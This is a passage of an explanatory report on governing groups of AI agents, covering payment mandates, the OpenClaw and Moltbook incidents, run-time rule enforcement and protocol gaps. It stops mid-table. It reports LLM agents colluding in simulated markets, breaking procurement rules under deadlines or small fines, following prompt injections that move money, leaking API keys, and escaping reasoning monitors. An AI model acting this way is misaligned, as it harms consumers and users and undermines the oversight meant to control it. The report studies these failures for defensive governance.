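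**Privacy.** Under AP2, the merchant receives the Checkout Mandate and the credential provider receives the Payment Mandate, so the supplier doesn't normally need to see the retailer's budget. The agent can also hide parts of a mandate that don't apply to the purchase, such as the names of other permitted suppliers. The separation is weaker if the supplier processes its own payments, because the processor also checks the Payment Mandate. The credential provider, which is best placed to keep the running total, necessarily learns when, where and how much the agent spends.

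**Revocation.** AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could reasonably finish its task. The mandates in its examples last an hour. The retailer's mandate would have to last a week, which gives a manipulated agent much longer to misuse it. AP2 also recommends that the shopping agent give users a way to manage active mandates, but treats similar controls on a trusted surface outside the agent as out of scope. A manager who cancelled a mandate in the agent's own software would have to rely on that software to stop using it, and an attacker who controlled the agent could ignore the cancellation. Asking the credential provider to block the card would be safer, although it would also stop the retailer's other payments with that card.

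**Disputed purchases.** If the retailer disputes an order, the two mandates and their receipts can show what the manager authorised, what the supplier offered and what the credential provider approved. The hashes let an investigator confirm that the records belong together, which makes them much better evidence than the three separate company logs in the A2A example. But the parties still have to produce the records, and AP2 doesn't specify how long they must keep them, how others can obtain them or how to decide the dispute. Card networks set the rules for assigning liability and can use the records as evidence.

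The evidence would be most useful when someone broke a limit. If the credential provider released $12,000 under a $10,000 budget, the signed records would show it, and the retailer would have a good argument for recovering the extra $2,000. If the supplier sent the wrong coffee, its signed checkout would show what it had promised. But if the agent bought the wrong coffee within its limits, the same records would support the supplier, and the retailer would probably have to bear the loss or try to recover it from the company that made the agent.

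## OpenClaw and Moltbook, where agents have no common organisation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users install on their own computers. Many of these agents have posted on Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents. Unlike companies that use AP2, which agree to check the same signed mandate before any money moves, people who run OpenClaw have no such agreement with one another. No organisation sets the permissions for all of these agents, so they operate in what Reid and colleagues call an open environment.

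### Who owns, runs and answers for each part

Peter Steinberger, a software developer, released OpenClaw in late 2025 as a weekend project. The program is a harness. Its user connects it to a language model, gives it access to files and accounts, and sends it requests through a messaging app such as Discord or Signal. OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat", a timer that starts the agent's loop every few hours, so the agent can act without a request from its user.

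Skills are packages of instructions and code for particular jobs, which users can add from a public registry called ClawHub. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) counts more than 10,700 published skills. Anyone can publish a skill, and an agent can acquire new ones without anyone's permission.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive promised that OpenClaw would stay open source in a foundation that OpenAI would support, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. The foundation, a US non-profit, followed in July and now looks after the code and ClawHub. It wants to be neutral ground for every AI company, but according to OpenClaw's announcement, Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI, which is also a major donor. The licence gives users some protection because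 it lets anyone copy and change the code. It also means that the foundation can fix a fault in the next version but can't make anybody install it.

Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that agents post, comment and vote in communities on particular topics, and people are only supposed to read. Meta announced in March that it was buying the site and that both founders would join its AI research unit (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*).

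Moltbook's original terms made the AI responsible for what agents posted, according to DigitalToday, which in effect left nobody responsible. A few days after Meta's purchase, the site made users responsible for their agents, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise" (quoted in AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*). Meta can rely on these terms as a contract with users, but someone harmed by an agent may not be a party to that contract and would still have to find out who runs the agent.

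Private users also fall outside most governance frameworks. A person who runs OpenClaw at home is the agent's principal and, in effect, its deployer, but IMDA's framework addresses organisations, and the EU AI Act's duties for deployers cover only professional use. A company that runs OpenClaw for work can follow IMDA's framework and must comply with the Act where it applies.

### What the agents did together

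An early study by Yee and Sharma (2026), which Ruan cites, reported more than 770,000 registered agents, of which 90,704 were active, and a 6.7% success rate on cooperative tasks. A later version of the study explains the success rate.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched 60,045 technical discussions from Moltbook's first three weeks for signs of cooperation. A discussion qualified if it had at least three agents, five comments and a technical keyword, and lasted at least 30 minutes. Only 164 did. Yee and Koh then gave each one a quality score between 0 and 1:

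*Q* = 0.30 × code + 0.30 × comment quality + 0.20 × tests + 0.20 × valid syntax

They counted a score of 0.5 or more as a success, which about 11 discussions achieved. Nobody had set these agents a task or checked whether they had solved one. Agents that settled a design question without writing any code could score at most 0.30, so they would count as failures. Code that was grammatically correct but useless could reach 0.5.

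The cooperative discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than single-agent discussions of similar length in the same communities. Yee and Koh warn that the cooperative ones may have involved harder problems, so this is weak evidence that the agents hindered each other. There is stronger evidence that sustained cooperation was rare, since fewer than 0.3% of technical discussions qualified. Most agents (93.5%) fell into a group with low activity.

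Other studies reached different conclusions about how social the agents were. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted each community's norms and enforced them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that agents influenced each other much less. According to an online summary, *Emergent Socialization in AI Agent Society*, individual agents barely adapted to the agents they dealt with. Both results could be right, because a model that reads a community's recent posts can match their style without adapting to any particular agent.

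*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), the largest of these studies, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Activity and popularity were as unevenly distributed as in human communities, and attention to posts faded in a similar way. But unlike in human communities, upvotes increased less than in proportion to the size of a discussion.

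*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the interaction on Moltbook was mostly a thin imitation of human behaviour online. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that Moltbook's agents had no shared task with real consequences, whereas the agents that coordinated in other incidents that year had a hard task and something at stake. If so, Moltbook is a poor guide to how purchasing agents would behave, since they would have money to spend and orders to fill.

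### How much of it came from people

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in its interactions. The site had that rule but no way to enforce it. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk, and a person could post directly while posing as an agent, so the number of registered agents is almost meaningless. It had reached 2.8 million on the homepage that *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces.

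Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used OpenClaw's heartbeat to estimate how many agents acted on their own. An agent that posts on a timer should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person who prompts it now and then makes the gaps uneven. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a coefficient below 0.5, which Li classes as autonomous. Another 54.8% were above 1.0, which Li classes as human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

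Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security flaw came to light, and operators then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that accounts with irregular timing had more attentive operators, but those operators didn't necessarily tell their agents what to write.

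The coefficient is a rough measure. If an agent woke every four hours but posted on only a random half of those occasions, its coefficient would be about 0.7 and Li would class it as unclear. Random skipping can't push the coefficient much above 1, but an outage can. Twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours give about 1.4, so an otherwise regular agent would look human-influenced unless the calculation left out the outage. Human influence can also go undetected, because a person might instruct an agent to advertise a cryptocurrency every four hours. Li found no significant association between the classification and either the content of posts or the ownership of accounts.

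The evidence that people were behind the most famous posts is stronger. Li traced six viral phenomena, including claims of consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one resulted from the platform's design and one was mixed. People staged the post in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a secret language, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*.

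To establish who caused a particular post, an investigator would also need the operator's own record of what they had told the agent to do.

### The exposed access tokens

On 31 January, Wiz found that a configuration mistake let anyone on the internet read and change Moltbook's database. Fortune (2026) reported that an outsider didn't need to log in. The database held 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Anyone with a token could post as the agent it belonged to. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. Moltbook closed the last gap, with Wiz's help, a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

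This was a failure of ordinary web security that could also have happened on a site for people. A governance framework could have helped if Moltbook had followed it, since a basic security review before launch should have caught the mistake. A framework that only the agents' deployers followed would have helped less, because a careful company could limit what its agent disclosed to Moltbook but couldn't inspect Moltbook's database.

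Moltbook could have reduced the damage with a protocol that required agents to sign posts with their own private keys, as they can sign mandates under AP2. A thief with a copy of the database couldn't then have signed as the agents, and readers' software could have detected altered posts. The email addresses and messages would still have leaked.

### Malicious skills and reachable installations

Ruan reports that the ClawHavoc attack involved 1,184 malicious skills. Web browsers and phones have long had similar problems with harmful add-ons, and IMDA's advice to restrict an agent's tools would apply to any company that used ClawHub. GovTech's list of approved tools, for example, would block a skill that nobody had reviewed. But a person at home has no cybersecurity team to draw up such a list. A better protocol could require publishers to sign their skills, but a signature on a skill, like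 one on an A2A Agent Card, wouldn't show that it was safe.

Agents that install skills unattended add a new danger. A person installing a skill might notice an odd description or an unfamiliar publisher, but an agent may select the skill because its description fits the task, and start using it before the agent's owner knows it is installed.

Ruan also cites the security company SecurityScorecard, which counted more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations in 82 countries that were exposed to the public internet. Outsiders could contact all of these, but attackers may have broken into far fewer. This too is mostly an ordinary security failure, although a break-in can do more harm when the program can use its owner's accounts. A company that followed IMDA's baseline safeguards should have restricted access. For everyone else, a safe default setting would help more than a framework or a protocol,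 because it would protect people who haven't read either one.

### Failures that depended on unattended agents

Text on Moltbook could also carry prompt injections. Li reports that Simula Research Laboratory found them in 2.6% of the site's content. An agent that woke every four hours and read 20 posts each time would encounter about three a day. A person who saw one would probably ignore it, but an agent might follow it while its owner was asleep. Simula's figure doesn't show how often these attempts worked.

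The database flaw could have made these attacks much more powerful. Wiz confirmed that it could edit existing posts without logging in, so an attacker could have placed instructions in a popular post that thousands of agents would read.

Wiz documented a case that shows how an agent can harm its own user without any attacker. Some of the 4,060 private conversations between agents contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text, and the open database exposed those keys to anyone who looked. Wiz attributes the sharing to agents in one passage and to users in another, so some people may have told their agents to do it. Wiz doesn't report that anyone misused the keys, but anyone who found one could have run up charges on its owner's account.

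IMDA's advice on limiting an agent's access would have applied if the owner was a company. Replacing the keys with reference codes, as Terminal 3's payroll system does, would have protected a private user too. A better protocol would have helped less, because MCP and A2A both provide safer routes for credentials but neither can stop a model from writing a key into an ordinary message. The harness could block such a message with a run-time rule against any outgoing text that looks like a key.

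It is unclear who would pay if an agent lost its user's money. Tech Policy Press' *Surprise the One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* describes an agent that transfers $500 in cryptocurrency because of a prompt injection. If the injection came from a Moltbook post, the site's new terms would put responsibility on the user, who is also the victim. An AP2 mandate that named the permitted payees could have stopped the transfer. But a user who gives an agent direct control of a cryptocurrency wallet has no credential provider to check the mandate.

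Ruan sees the database breach, the malicious skills and the exposed installations as symptoms of missing institutions. This explanation fits the malicious skills on ClawHub reasonably well, because a registry open to everyone needs somebody to screen submissions. It fits the breach less well, because Moltbook fixed the database in an evening without any new institution.

### What the responses changed

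Moltbook's most measurable success was in reducing bulk posting. According to Li, four accounts produced about 32% of all comments before the site intervened and 0.5% afterwards. In March, Moltbook reportedly also cancelled every agent's token and required a person to verify each agent before it could return. Verification makes it easier to trace an agent to its owner, but it can't show whether the owner or the model wrote a given post.

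Tencent has given OpenClaw full-time maintainers for security and ClawHub and a direct line for sharing vulnerabilities, and OpenAI has provided its own security tool. OpenClaw also says the foundation has convened councils on agent identity and evaluation. Its announcement gives no figures for malicious skills or exposed installations, so it is hard to tell how much safer users are. Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation*, a profile on a jobs site, lists as a criticism that security defaults are still off in OpenClaw 2.0. That is a weak source, but if it is correct, the maintainers have yet to make the change that would protect the most people.

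Large companies have built more controlled versions of OpenClaw. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs it inside a secure environment, and Microsoft's Scout gives each agent its own identity and adds security controls for businesses. A company that uses one of these can apply its governance framework much as it would to any other agent, but it has no control over outside agents that its own agents may meet on Moltbook.

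The government response was more limited. By February, China's industry ministry had issued a security notice about OpenClaw, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger*. Careful users may check their settings after reading a notice, but installations whose owners never read it stay unrepaired. In July, the foundation reported that people were creating 4.5 million new OpenClaw agents a week.

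## Experiments with rules enforced while agents act

Security notices and terms of use affect an agent's behavior only if somebody acts on them. Some researchers propose a third approach, alongside governance frameworks and protocols, in which software outside the agents checks their conduct against rules as they act and applies consequences. Most tests of this approach have taken place in simulated markets.

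### How run-time rules work

A full system has four parts. An action log records what each agent has done. A rule describes a sequence of actions that the organisation wants to prevent. Before each new action, a decision procedure compares the log with the rule and allows the action, blocks it or escalates it to a person. If an agent breaks the rule anyway, a sanction follows, such as a fine or a loss of permissions.

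*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains why the rule has to cover sequences of actions. An agent may be doing its job when it reads a customer database or emails an outsider, but if it reads the database and then sends the email, it may be leaking customer data. Access control could prevent this by removing either permission, but the agent would also lose the legitimate uses of that permission. A prompt could tell the agent not to combine the two steps, but the agent could still do so.

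They express a rule as a function:

risk of violation = *f*(agent, its actions so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

The last input lets a rule take other agents into account. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers' confidential information from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, each may stay within its permissions while together they breach the barrier between advisers and traders. A rule can respond by requiring human approval, and it determines when to ask and what to show the reviewer. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

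The checks have to run outside the agent and cover every route to an action. Otherwise, an agent that can write code could send email with its own program instead of the tool that the company monitors.

### The rule that stops the third coffee order

The retailer's rule is short. If *S* is the total of this week's orders and *x* is the new order, the software should

block the order if *S* + *x* > $10,000.

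The first two orders bring *S* to $8,000, so the software blocks the third.

A better message format wouldn't be enough, because *S* isn't a property of any one order. With a field for the weekly budget, the supplier's software would compare each $4,000 order with the $10,000 limit and accept all three. A field for the remaining budget would work only if something calculated the figure from a record of earlier orders, and the figure would be out of date as soon as another agent bought something.

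All of the retailer's agents must also use the same record. Suppose three helper agents each place one of the orders and each keeps its own log. Every helper finds that *S* is zero and goes ahead. With a shared log, the software blocks whichever order comes last. It has to check the total and record the new order in a single step. Otherwise, two helpers that checked at the same moment, with $4,000 already committed, would both calculate $8,000 and together take the total to $12,000. Ordinary databases can prevent this.

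Neither MCP nor A2A provides such a record. Kang and Diponegoro found no tamper-evident log in either specification. The retailer can keep its own record without a standard, but independent shops that shared a budget would have to agree on who kept the record.

The rule also needs a definition of "week". If the total resets at midnight on Sunday, an agent could spend $10,000 just before midnight and another $10,000 just after. Adding up the spending from the past seven days instead prevents this.

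The software can block an order that would break the budget, so no sanction is necessary. Collusion between firms is harder to stop because there may be no single action to block.

### An experiment on collusion

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether enforced rules could stop agents from colluding. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. In every round, both agents chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of a product fell as their combined output *Q* rose:

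price = α − *Q*/β

This is a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Each agent was prompted to maximise its firm's long-run profit. It saw the results of the past 30 rounds and kept its own notes, but it couldn't message its rival.

The experiment replicates one from 2024 by Lin and colleagues, in which α was 100 and β was 2. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival. Two competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn about $1,444 a round. If each instead made only its cheaper product, and made 60 units of it, each would earn $1,800 and customers would pay $70 a unit instead of about $63. The agents don't need to agree to do this, since each can learn from the history that it earns more when both firms make only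 their cheaper product.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself and with the other two, making six pairs. They ran each pair 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

- **No rule.** The agents simply pursued profit.
- **A rule in the prompt.** The prompt prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the agents' decisions.
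- **Enforced rules.** Software monitored the market and applied sanctions.

The monitoring software used fixed thresholds and no language model. It checked for firms changing output in step, output levels that stayed unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrated on one product. Firms received a warning for a first violation, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms that kept violating the rules could be suspended from the market, while those that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced their penalties. The rules were in a public file, and each log entry identified the version in force, so an auditor could trace every sanction to a rule.

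The researchers measured collusion by how far each firm's specialisation and each product's concentration exceeded the competitive level. They sorted runs into five tiers, from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). A run was severe if specialisation was more than 150% above the competitive level, if concentration was more than 80% above it, or if specialisation was more than 100% above it and concentration was more than 50% above it.

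| Outcome | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier for all six pairs. Putting the rule in the prompt made only a small overall difference, which could be due to chance, and the effect varied by model. With the rule in the prompt, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for the Grok-4 Fast pair but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for the GPT-5 Mini pair.

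The agents did not always comply with the rules, and the software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. Every run still showed at least mild signs of collusion.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect through deterrence. Collusion stops paying when

*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from collusion,

where *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction and *S* here is the expected cost of that sanction. In the example above, collusion adds about $356 a round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, so it would deter a firm that expected to pay it at least 57% of the time. A 100% fine would need only a 20% chance.

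Two features of the design may make the result look better than it is. The researchers measured success by specialisation and concentration, the same two things the software punished, so agents could have learned to avoid both while still keeping prices high. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines could account for part of that. The agents under enforced rules also received a notice every round with their status and advice to diversify, whereas the rule in the prompt never changed, so better instructions may explain some of the improvement.

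### Other tests of written and enforced rules

A smaller experiment helps separate the effects of penalties from those of instructions. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two agents set prices for 300 rounds. On Garra's index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With a prompt that stressed protecting profit, the agents averaged 0.569. A warning that somebody was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.242. Penalties that grew with sustained overcharging reduced it to 0.080, although the agents saw only that their profits had fallen and didn't know why. Garra used one model and seven runs per condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

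Weak penalties work less well. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a similar pricing game in which a language model acted as warden and set the fines. The agents' extra profit fell only from 44% to 39% of what a monopoly would have gained. The fines came to a few percent of profits, far below the rates Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used, so the deterrence condition may not have held.

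Written rules can also work. In another simulation, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a simple instruction to avoid collusion was "remarkably effective", with prices falling almost to cost. The small model in the warden study raised prices even further when given such an instruction, although a newer model followed it better. Written rules are therefore unreliable, and a company can't know how well one works without testing it on its own model.

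### Why agents break written rules

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) investigated what makes agents ignore a rule in their prompt. The researchers set up a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's Slack workspace and asked it to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation in the prompt covered purchases over $1,000. The two suppliers with the relevant certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, while three without it charged about $3,000 and delivered faster. The researchers tested 12 models, repeating each request 25 times.

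The prompt's wording had a large effect on compliance. When the models were told that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, with no mention of fines, ten of the 12 always complied. When they were told only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%. Across all combinations of wording and fines, the most compliant model followed the regulation 89.5% of the time and the least compliant 43.5%.

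Mentioning a small fine often reduced compliance. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time with the strict wording alone, but only 34% of the time when the prompt also mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, compliance returned to 100%. People can behave similarly. In a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, parents collected their children late more often after a daycare centre introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

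This result is consistent with the collusion experiment, where the fines were large and the software imposed them often. In the supplier experiment, the researchers put the chance of an "unlikely" audit at about 20%, which makes the expected fine $480, while a certified supplier cost at least $2,400 more.

Social signals both raised and lowered compliance. With a neutrally worded regulation and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time when the prompt included news that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit reduced compliance, though the effect was statistically significant for only two models. When a manager gave general permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine.

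Urgency reduced compliance the most. Under the neutral wording and small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when an employee mentioned a deadline. Adding an instruction to obey the law regardless of what users asked restored full compliance in only one model.

These results come from single recommendations, and the assistant didn't place any orders. Even so, Okamoto and colleagues make a good case for checking each transaction. Software could block any order over $1,000 from an uncertified supplier, regardless of deadlines or the manager's budget. Reading the agent's explanation would be a less dependable way to catch violations. The models mentioned the regulation in 96% of the violations, but the two models with the most violations that didn't mention it were among the four most compliant overall.

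### Lending agents that each pass their own checks

Checking every action can still miss harm that appears only in the overall results. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, show how this could happen in lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has short credit histories, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are less certain. Each lending component, a program that approves or rejects applications, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty:

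score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

The number λ sets how cautious the component is. Suppose λ is 0.3 and two applicants both have an estimate of 0.50. The first has an uncertainty of 0.30 and scores 0.41. The second, who has a short credit history, has an uncertainty of 0.65 and scores 0.305. If the cut-off is 0.35, the component approves only the first. The component passes its fairness check, which requires the same decision for applicants with the same score, but applicants with short credit histories get fewer loans.

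The paper shows that this is possible with a mathematical counterexample and illustrates it with a simulation. It has no data from real lending, and the simulated components follow simple formulas rather than using language models. In the simulation, 200 components became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no check failed. When software monitored the overall gap and restricted the most cautious components, the gap stayed at 5.2 points. That software had immediate, accurate information about the gap, which a real lender might lack.

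The example shows less about agents acting together than the paper's title suggests. A single component would also approve fewer people with short histories, and a lender could discover this by comparing its approval rates for the two groups. The check on individual components measured the wrong thing. The shared signal makes the problem worse because it influences all the components in the same way, so an applicant rejected by one is less likely to be approved by another. As with the retailer's budget, a rule about the overall gap in approval rates needs a common record, which here must also include each applicant's group.

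### Who writes the rules and what they miss

The retailer can write its own spending rule and has good reason to enforce it. Colluding firms profit from collusion, so neither has much reason to install software that would fine them. A regulator or marketplace would have to run the software, and would need access to both firms' output and the power to collect fines. In the experiment, the researchers had this access and power from the start. They also chose the thresholds and fines after pilot runs, whereas firms in a real market would probably lobby over them.

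Some goals are hard to turn into a rule. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't cover principles such as dignity, which are hard to measure statistically. Collusion is also hard to define by its results, since a firm may specialise in one product only because it can make it more cheaply. An agent's reasoning may not reveal collusion either. In the warden study, researchers altered a model's internal activity so that its behaviour ranged from almost fully competitive to highly collusive. Another model that read its reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% whatever the behaviour. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites a separate study in which monitoring of agents' reasoning also missed collusion.

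The harm from a mistake depends on what action the software takes. Wrongly blocking a coffee order might leave a shop short for a day, but wrongly suspending a firm could hurt its customers and reduce the competition that the rule is meant to protect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds to avoid false alarms and accepted that they would miss some early collusion. Their software rejected 244 requests for suspension because the evidence hadn't persisted long enough. They don't report how often it fined a firm that was competing fairly, which a regulator would need to know. An error in the retailer's rule is much easier to find, because anyone can add up the orders.

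### Whether simulated markets resemble real ones

Simulated markets leave out much of what affects real competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their market had only two firms, no contracts and no way for a new firm to enter. When Garra added a third seller that set prices at random around the old competitive level, the two agents' prices fell below the competitive benchmark for the new market. Enforcement might therefore be less necessary in a market with many sellers.

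*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that real markets also have features that help firms collude, such as stable competitors and predictable demand. It adds that nobody can measure collusion precisely in a real market because the demand curve is unknown. Both points are fair, but they show only that the simulations could either overstate or understate collusion.

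*Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier interventions, including the one in the Cournot market, acted on collusion as it was forming. A regulator would often step in only after prices had been high for years. Real firms could also respond to fines by changing their agents' prompts or models, or by learning to stay just below the thresholds. The simulated firms' owners had no chance to do either.

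The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a written rule can fail than that a particular system of fines would work in a real industry. The retailer's spending rule depends much less on how realistic the simulations are, because it blocks the order regardless of what the agent has learned about profit.

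## Three studies of what frameworks and protocols leave out

The retailer's spending rule works because the retailer writes it, runs it and bears the cost if it fails. Larger groups of agents may have no such owner. Three studies from 2026 examine what the rules for these groups lack. Kang and Diponegoro compare protocols with the procedures of a committee. Ruan compares frameworks, and the agents built on OpenClaw, with the institutions of a society. Reid and colleagues ask who can act when agents fail together.

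### Scores for five protocols

Kang and Diponegoro rated five protocols, as they stood in June 2026, on six criteria:

- **Membership:** rules for admitting and removing participants and giving them roles
- **Deliberation:** a structure for making claims, challenging them and replying
- **Voting:** a way to combine preferences, with a quorum and rounds
- **Dissent:** a record of minority views in the final decision
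- **Human escalation:** conditions and mechanisms for sending a decision to a person
- **Audit:** a tamper-evident log from which someone can reconstruct the decision

Most of the criteria come from theories of how people decide things together, including Jürgen Habermas's work on public argument and *Robert's Rules of Order*, a handbook for running meetings. The case for escalation and audit also draws on regulation, such as the EU AI Act. For each criterion, a protocol scores two points if its specification fully meets it, one if it partly meets it and none otherwise, for a maximum of 12. Software that a company adds on top of the specification earns no points.

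| Protocol | What it is for | Criteria partly met | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connecting agents to tools | Audit | 1 |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Passing tasks between agents | Membership | 1 |
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | Structured conversation between agents | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Routing messages across a network of agents | None | 0 |
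| ERC-8004 | Recording agents' identity and reputation on a blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

No protocol fully met any criterion, and together they earned six of a possible 60 points. ANP identifies agents without a central registry, but it does not define groups that agents can join. ERC-8004, a draft standard, has separate registries for agents' identities, feedback about agents and checks by outside validators. It earned its audit point because blockchain records are hard to alter unnoticed, although they were not designed for reconstructing a group's decisions.

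The ACP ratings need more caution than the others. Kang and Diponegoro describe ACP as an IBM Research protocol in which agents take roles and negotiate by proposing, accepting, rejecting or countering. They give it only one point for deliberation because such negotiation is between two parties. They give version numbers for MCP and A2A but not for ACP, for which they cite only a code repository, so it is unclear which text they scored. They also date A2A's move to the Linux Foundation to 2026, but it happened in June 2025.

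Some of the other points are debatable too, so a one-point difference between two protocols means very little. MCP's point for audit depends partly on its sessions, which its maintainers removed in July. A2A gets no point for audit, although one of its official example extensions links records from different agents.

Kang works at DoiT International, a cloud services company, and the paper lists no affiliation for Diponegoro.

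### Whether agents need to vote

Kang and Diponegoro illustrate their criteria with five agents that must decide whether a software design meets compliance rules. One agent objects that there is no evidence of encrypted storage. The agents then vote on a sliding scale, and nobody sees the votes until all are in. The objector's dissent stays on record, and the decision goes to a vice-president if average confidence falls below 0.6. Existing protocols can carry these messages, but the receiving software would not recognise them as votes or dissents. A shared format would help companies whose agents make decisions this way.

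However, an organisation can govern its agents without asking them to vote. Under the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, people make the decisions, and Terminal 3's payroll system makes its agent obey limits that a director has signed. If the retailer used three helper agents and they voted two to one to place the third coffee order, the vote would not authorise the order, because only the retailer can change the budget.

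Voting can also add less accuracy than it appears to. Suppose each of three agents is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

If all three agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Agents also tend to move towards whatever view seems to have the most support. Reid and colleagues suggest using different models, hiding answers until every agent has responded, and adding an agent to argue the opposite case. The sealed ballots in the compliance example already hide answers in this way, and a voting standard could require them.

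Voting is easier to justify when agents act for different principals, such as independent shops that share a budget. But somebody must first decide who gets a vote. On Moltbook, one vote per agent would have given the average owner 88 votes. The shop owners could also vote on the rules and have their agents follow them, which would keep the decision with the people whose money is at stake.

### Whether a request for user input counts as escalation

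All five protocols score zero for human escalation, which seems too strict for MCP and A2A. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question. Kang and Diponegoro regard this as asking for input, not as sending a decision to someone with authority over it. That description fits when the supplier's server asks the retailer's manager for a delivery address. But if the server asks whether to go ahead with the third coffee order, and the manager can refuse, the manager is making the decision.

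The criterion has two parts, conditions and mechanisms, and meeting one part earns a point. MCP's elicitation feature arguably supplies a mechanism. The case for A2A is stronger, because an agent can pause a task to wait for human approval. One more point each would bring MCP and A2A to two points, and four of the five protocols would be tied.

Both protocols lack the conditions, and Kang and Diponegoro's example, average confidence below 0.6, shows how hard it is to choose a good one. An agent that is confidently wrong would never trigger it, and Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate their confidence. The purchasing agent might be very confident about all three coffee orders. A condition based on the week's total spending would work better, but a protocol's designers can't know which total matters to a particular shop.

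The paper concludes that governance is a missing layer above today's protocols, not merely a missing feature. But it also says that A2A extensions could in theory meet all six criteria and that the gap could narrow significantly within six to 12 months, which makes governance sound like a missing feature, at least for A2A. The argument is stronger for MCP, because every agent would have to act as both client and server to take part in a group decision.

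### Sixteen institutions for a society of agents

Ruan, of the NetX Foundation, uses a theory by the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Parsons held that every viable society must perform four functions: obtaining resources (adaptation), setting and pursuing goals (goal attainment), keeping its members working together (integration) and preserving its values (latency). The part of society that performs each function must itself perform all four. A political system, for instance, needs money, officials, a way to reconcile competing interests and a source of legitimacy. Dividing each function into four gives sixteen cells, and Ruan assigns an institution to each.

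The table gives these institutions in plainer terms, with OpenClaw's score out of four for each.

| Function | Institutions and scores | Total out of 16 |
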